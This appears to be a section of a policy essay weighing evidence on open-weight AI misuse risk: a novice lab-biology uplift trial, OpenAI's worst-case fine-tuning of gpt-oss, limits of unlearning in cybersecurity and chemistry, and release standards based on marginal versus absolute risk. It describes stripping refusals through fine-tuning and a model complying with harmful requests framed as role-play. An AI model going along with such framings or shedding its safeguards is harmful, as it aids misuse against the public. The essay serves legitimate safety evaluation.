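A model that answers biology questions well may still be of little use to someone doing laboratory work. The best evidence on this comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial run from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

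The participants worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

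The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is far too small to be meaningful, since one more success in the group with language models would have made the counts equal.

People with language models did better on less demanding measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range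 from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect on finishing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would succeed. Success was rarer than that, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Still, the results suggest that the participants lacked more than written information. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any other resource, including any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep equipment sterile. Participants got good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but heavier use of the models didn't predict success at it. They struggled with assembling DNA, for which the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and a novice would have trouble noticing such errors.

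Novices did much better with models when the work was entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models beat those without on seven of eight benchmarks. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. A high score on a digital test, by a model or a person using one, is evidently a poor guide to what a beginner can do by hand.

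If access to models barely changed how many people finished the tasks in the laboratory trial, removing the models' biology knowledge couldn't have changed that number much either. This applies only to these novices and these models, and the uncertainty is wide enough to include a substantial effect. The result could differ for a trained biologist, who could spot a wrong answer and might need help with only one step. The trial also didn't test whether models help people obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

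Models have improved a great deal since the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August 2025, two weeks before the trial ended, and the leading open-weight models are now about three months behind closed ones in general ability. Anyone can therefore download a model that is more capable overall than those in the trial. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, one of the weaknesses that held their participants back. They caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Better models may help more with planning and diagnosis, but text answers still can't supply manual skill, and only another trial could show how much more these models help.

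### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes a harder test than giving a novice an ordinary model. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied what a skilled adversary could do with it. The researchers assumed the adversary had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

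Further training reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving the model's score on a general science test. The effect on dangerous ability differed sharply between the two fields.

In biology, the retrained model did substantially better than the released version, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. On long written answers about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. This is some of the most relevant evidence on procedures because it suggests that the ability to diagnose failures was harder to add than the ability to answer questions, though it doesn't follow that it would be harder to remove.

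In cybersecurity, the extra training made almost no difference to the model's performance. The model had never refused the tests, so removing refusals had no effect, and it seldom used the web browser that had helped in biology. Its score on professional-level hacking exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers supplied hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses: the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon on promising ideas.

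The study also includes a small natural test of data filtering. OpenAI had cut several sets of biology texts in gpt-oss's pretraining data by roughly half, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without that reduction. This doesn't contradict the results in *Deep Ignorance*, because halving some of the relevant text is a much weaker measure than removing nearly all of it.

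Overall, the retrained models scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. In SecureBio's external biology tests, the retrained biology version was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reaches a similar conclusion for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released the model.

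These results are now dated, especially in cybersecurity. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), an essay from Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models, cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and written working exploits without human guidance. By October an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could also build exploits from start to finish.

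### Cybersecurity: losing facts and keeping the skill

The reasons for gpt-oss's failures suggest that much of a model's dangerous ability in cybersecurity doesn't come from the texts a developer would put in a forget set, so unlearning may work poorly there. If a model fails because it manages its time badly, training it to be a better coding assistant will probably make it a better attacker too. The rapid progress since 2025 fits this explanation, although developers may also have trained their models on security work.

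Finding a flaw also doesn't depend only on recall, because the model usually has the program and any error messages to work from. It can study them, form a guess and test it. A model that can no longer recall a list of known attacks may still detect that a program doesn't check the length of its input.

Unlearning can remove some information useful to an attacker, such as details of a particular system or a rarely documented technique. This would slow an attacker most when the system is closed to inspection, and less when the software is open source, since anyone can give the code to the model.

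The available results don't establish how much practical ability survives unlearning. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, for example, reports a fall in cybersecurity accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. The unlearning studies described in earlier sections didn't test whether their models could break into a vulnerable system before and after unlearning.

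Developers already use challenges that would suit such a comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes 50 from the security company Irregular. Forty test separate skills and ten test long tasks. Running both kinds on an unlearned model could show whether it had lost individual skills, the ability to combine them, or neither. Failing the challenges would be stronger evidence that a model is safe than passing them would be that it is dangerous, because they take place on isolated systems without active defenders and don't test whether a model can keep its access to a system or attack a well-protected target.

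Another approach is to favour defenders instead of removing cyber ability. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) hypothesizes that some skills, such as detecting attacks and strengthening systems, may help defenders more, while others, such as evading detection, help attackers. The company offers researchers computing credits to test whether fine-tuning can improve the first group without much improving the second. But defenders need to find flaws to fix them, so the skill that most worries people helps both sides.

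### Chemistry: a small test and few studies

Chemistry procedures, like those in biology, combine specialist facts with hands-on work, so if the argument about specialist facts is right, unlearning could have some effect. There is very little evidence to test this.

WMDP has far fewer questions on chemistry (408) than on biology or cybersecurity, which makes each chemistry score less precise. If a model gets about half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

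1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where n is the number of questions. This gives about 5 percentage points for chemistry, 3 for biology and 2 for cybersecurity. The problem gets worse in a durability test that fine-tunes the model on some questions and holds back others. Holding back a fifth of the chemistry questions would leave about 82, with a margin of about 11 points, wide enough to hide a real loss or a real recovery.

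The main RMU experiments used forget sets for biology and cybersecurity. *Deep Ignorance*, which provides the strongest evidence on filtering, covers only biology, and the modules that Roland and colleagues tested didn't include chemistry. TAR's developers reported lasting protection in chemistry, but the later retests produced their clearest results in biology, so the chemistry claim has had less scrutiny.

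Companies' own tests have a similar gap. OpenAI treats biology and chemistry as one category of risk, but the main tests in its gpt-oss study cover only biology. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports strong chemistry capabilities but names expert-level biology as the area of highest concern. Putting biology first is reasonable if biological attacks could cause the most deaths, but it leaves developers with little basis for claims about chemistry.

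The firmest chemistry result comes from Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, where removing refusals from the largest Llama model raised compliance with harmful chemistry requests from 6% to 86%, much as in the other two fields, and left the model's knowledge intact. Unlearning results from biology may not carry over to chemistry. A biology forget set can draw on thousands of research papers about particular organisms, whereas much of the chemistry behind a hazardous procedure also appears in ordinary textbooks. Unlearning that chemistry could therefore remove more harmless knowledge, but nobody seems to have measured this.

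### Inkling and later releases

Thinking Machines released an open-weight model called Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. Its assessment is a more recent example of the approach that OpenAI took with gpt-oss. The company ran three kinds of test:

- **Internal tests** covered what the model knew about dangerous subjects and whether it could put that knowledge to use in realistic settings. They also covered harmful requests in text, images and sound.
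- **Outside tests** came from four organisations. FAR.AI handled cybersecurity and the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, while the others tested general misuse, conversations with vulnerable people and loss of control.
- **A fine-tuning study** tried to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) adds that the tests covered help with procedures as well as knowledge, and included versions of the model with suppressed refusals. Including those versions is an important improvement on testing only the released one. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

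That conclusion doesn't mean that Inkling's safeguards are durable. The model card says that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that are phrased indirectly or framed as role-play. It recommends adding filters, but an adversary with a private copy can leave them out.

The comparison was also fairly easy to pass, because a model that is behind its rivals will usually add little risk, whether or not its safeguards work. Inkling was not the most capable open-weight model even when it came out. On a test of command-line tasks, for example, it scored 63.8%, while GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%.

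In November 2026, Thinking Machines took a more cautious approach with its next model. Customers could at first use and fine-tune it through the company's service, and the weights would follow once outside safety testing was complete (Thinking Machines, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). This delay is useful because a company can still withdraw a hosted model. How useful depends on whether a bad test result would really stop the release, and the company announced that it intended to publish the weights the following week.

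### Absolute capability or added risk

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both judged their releases mainly by marginal risk, meaning how much risk a release adds beyond that of the models people already have. They could instead have judged absolute capability, meaning how much harm the model could help someone do, regardless of what else is available. The same test scores can support opposite decisions under the two standards.

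Marginal risk is a sensible standard for a single release decision. If an adversary can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, withholding another prevents little misuse and denies researchers and businesses the benefits of open weights.

The trouble comes when many developers reason in this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability, and that experts consider 60 unacceptable. If each new model scores 2 points more than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little. After five releases the best model scores

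50 + 5 × 2 = 60

and no single company made the decision to get there. The gpt-oss researchers recognise this danger and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

Critics also object to letting companies choose their own baselines. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls OpenAI's baseline a moving target, tied to the company's own framework and set without outside oversight. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Poorly tested releases can therefore raise the baseline that a more careful developer uses.

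Measuring the baseline is difficult too. OpenAI trained its own model to be as dangerous as possible but didn't do the same to its competitors' models. That probably understated what the competitors' models could do and so overstated how much gpt-oss added, which makes the decision to release it look more cautious. A developer that compared its released model, with its refusals intact, to a rival's modified one would understate how much its own model added. A fair comparison would put the same effort into modifying both.

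Thinking Machines accepts that a model isn't safe to release just because it is less capable than the best existing models. It says it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make existing capabilities easier to misuse. This is sensible because a model can add risk without outscoring its rivals. A beginner may get more help from a model that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment than from one that knows slightly more biology but reads only text.

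An absolute threshold avoids the gradual drift, but once one developer has released a model that exceeds it, developers who still observe it give up the benefits of release without removing the danger. The threshold works best if it applies to every developer, or if governments use it to decide when other defences must be ready, such as DNA synthesis screening and faster repair of software flaws.

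The benefit of a durable safeguard also depends on the choice of baseline. If a model is no more capable than an unprotected rival, even perfect unlearning would do little to reduce misuse, because an adversary could use the rival. Perfect unlearning on the most capable open-weight model could keep a new ability out of reach until somebody publishes an equally capable model without the safeguard. A developer that considers only marginal risk therefore has little reason to invest in durability unless it expects its model to be more capable than its rivals.
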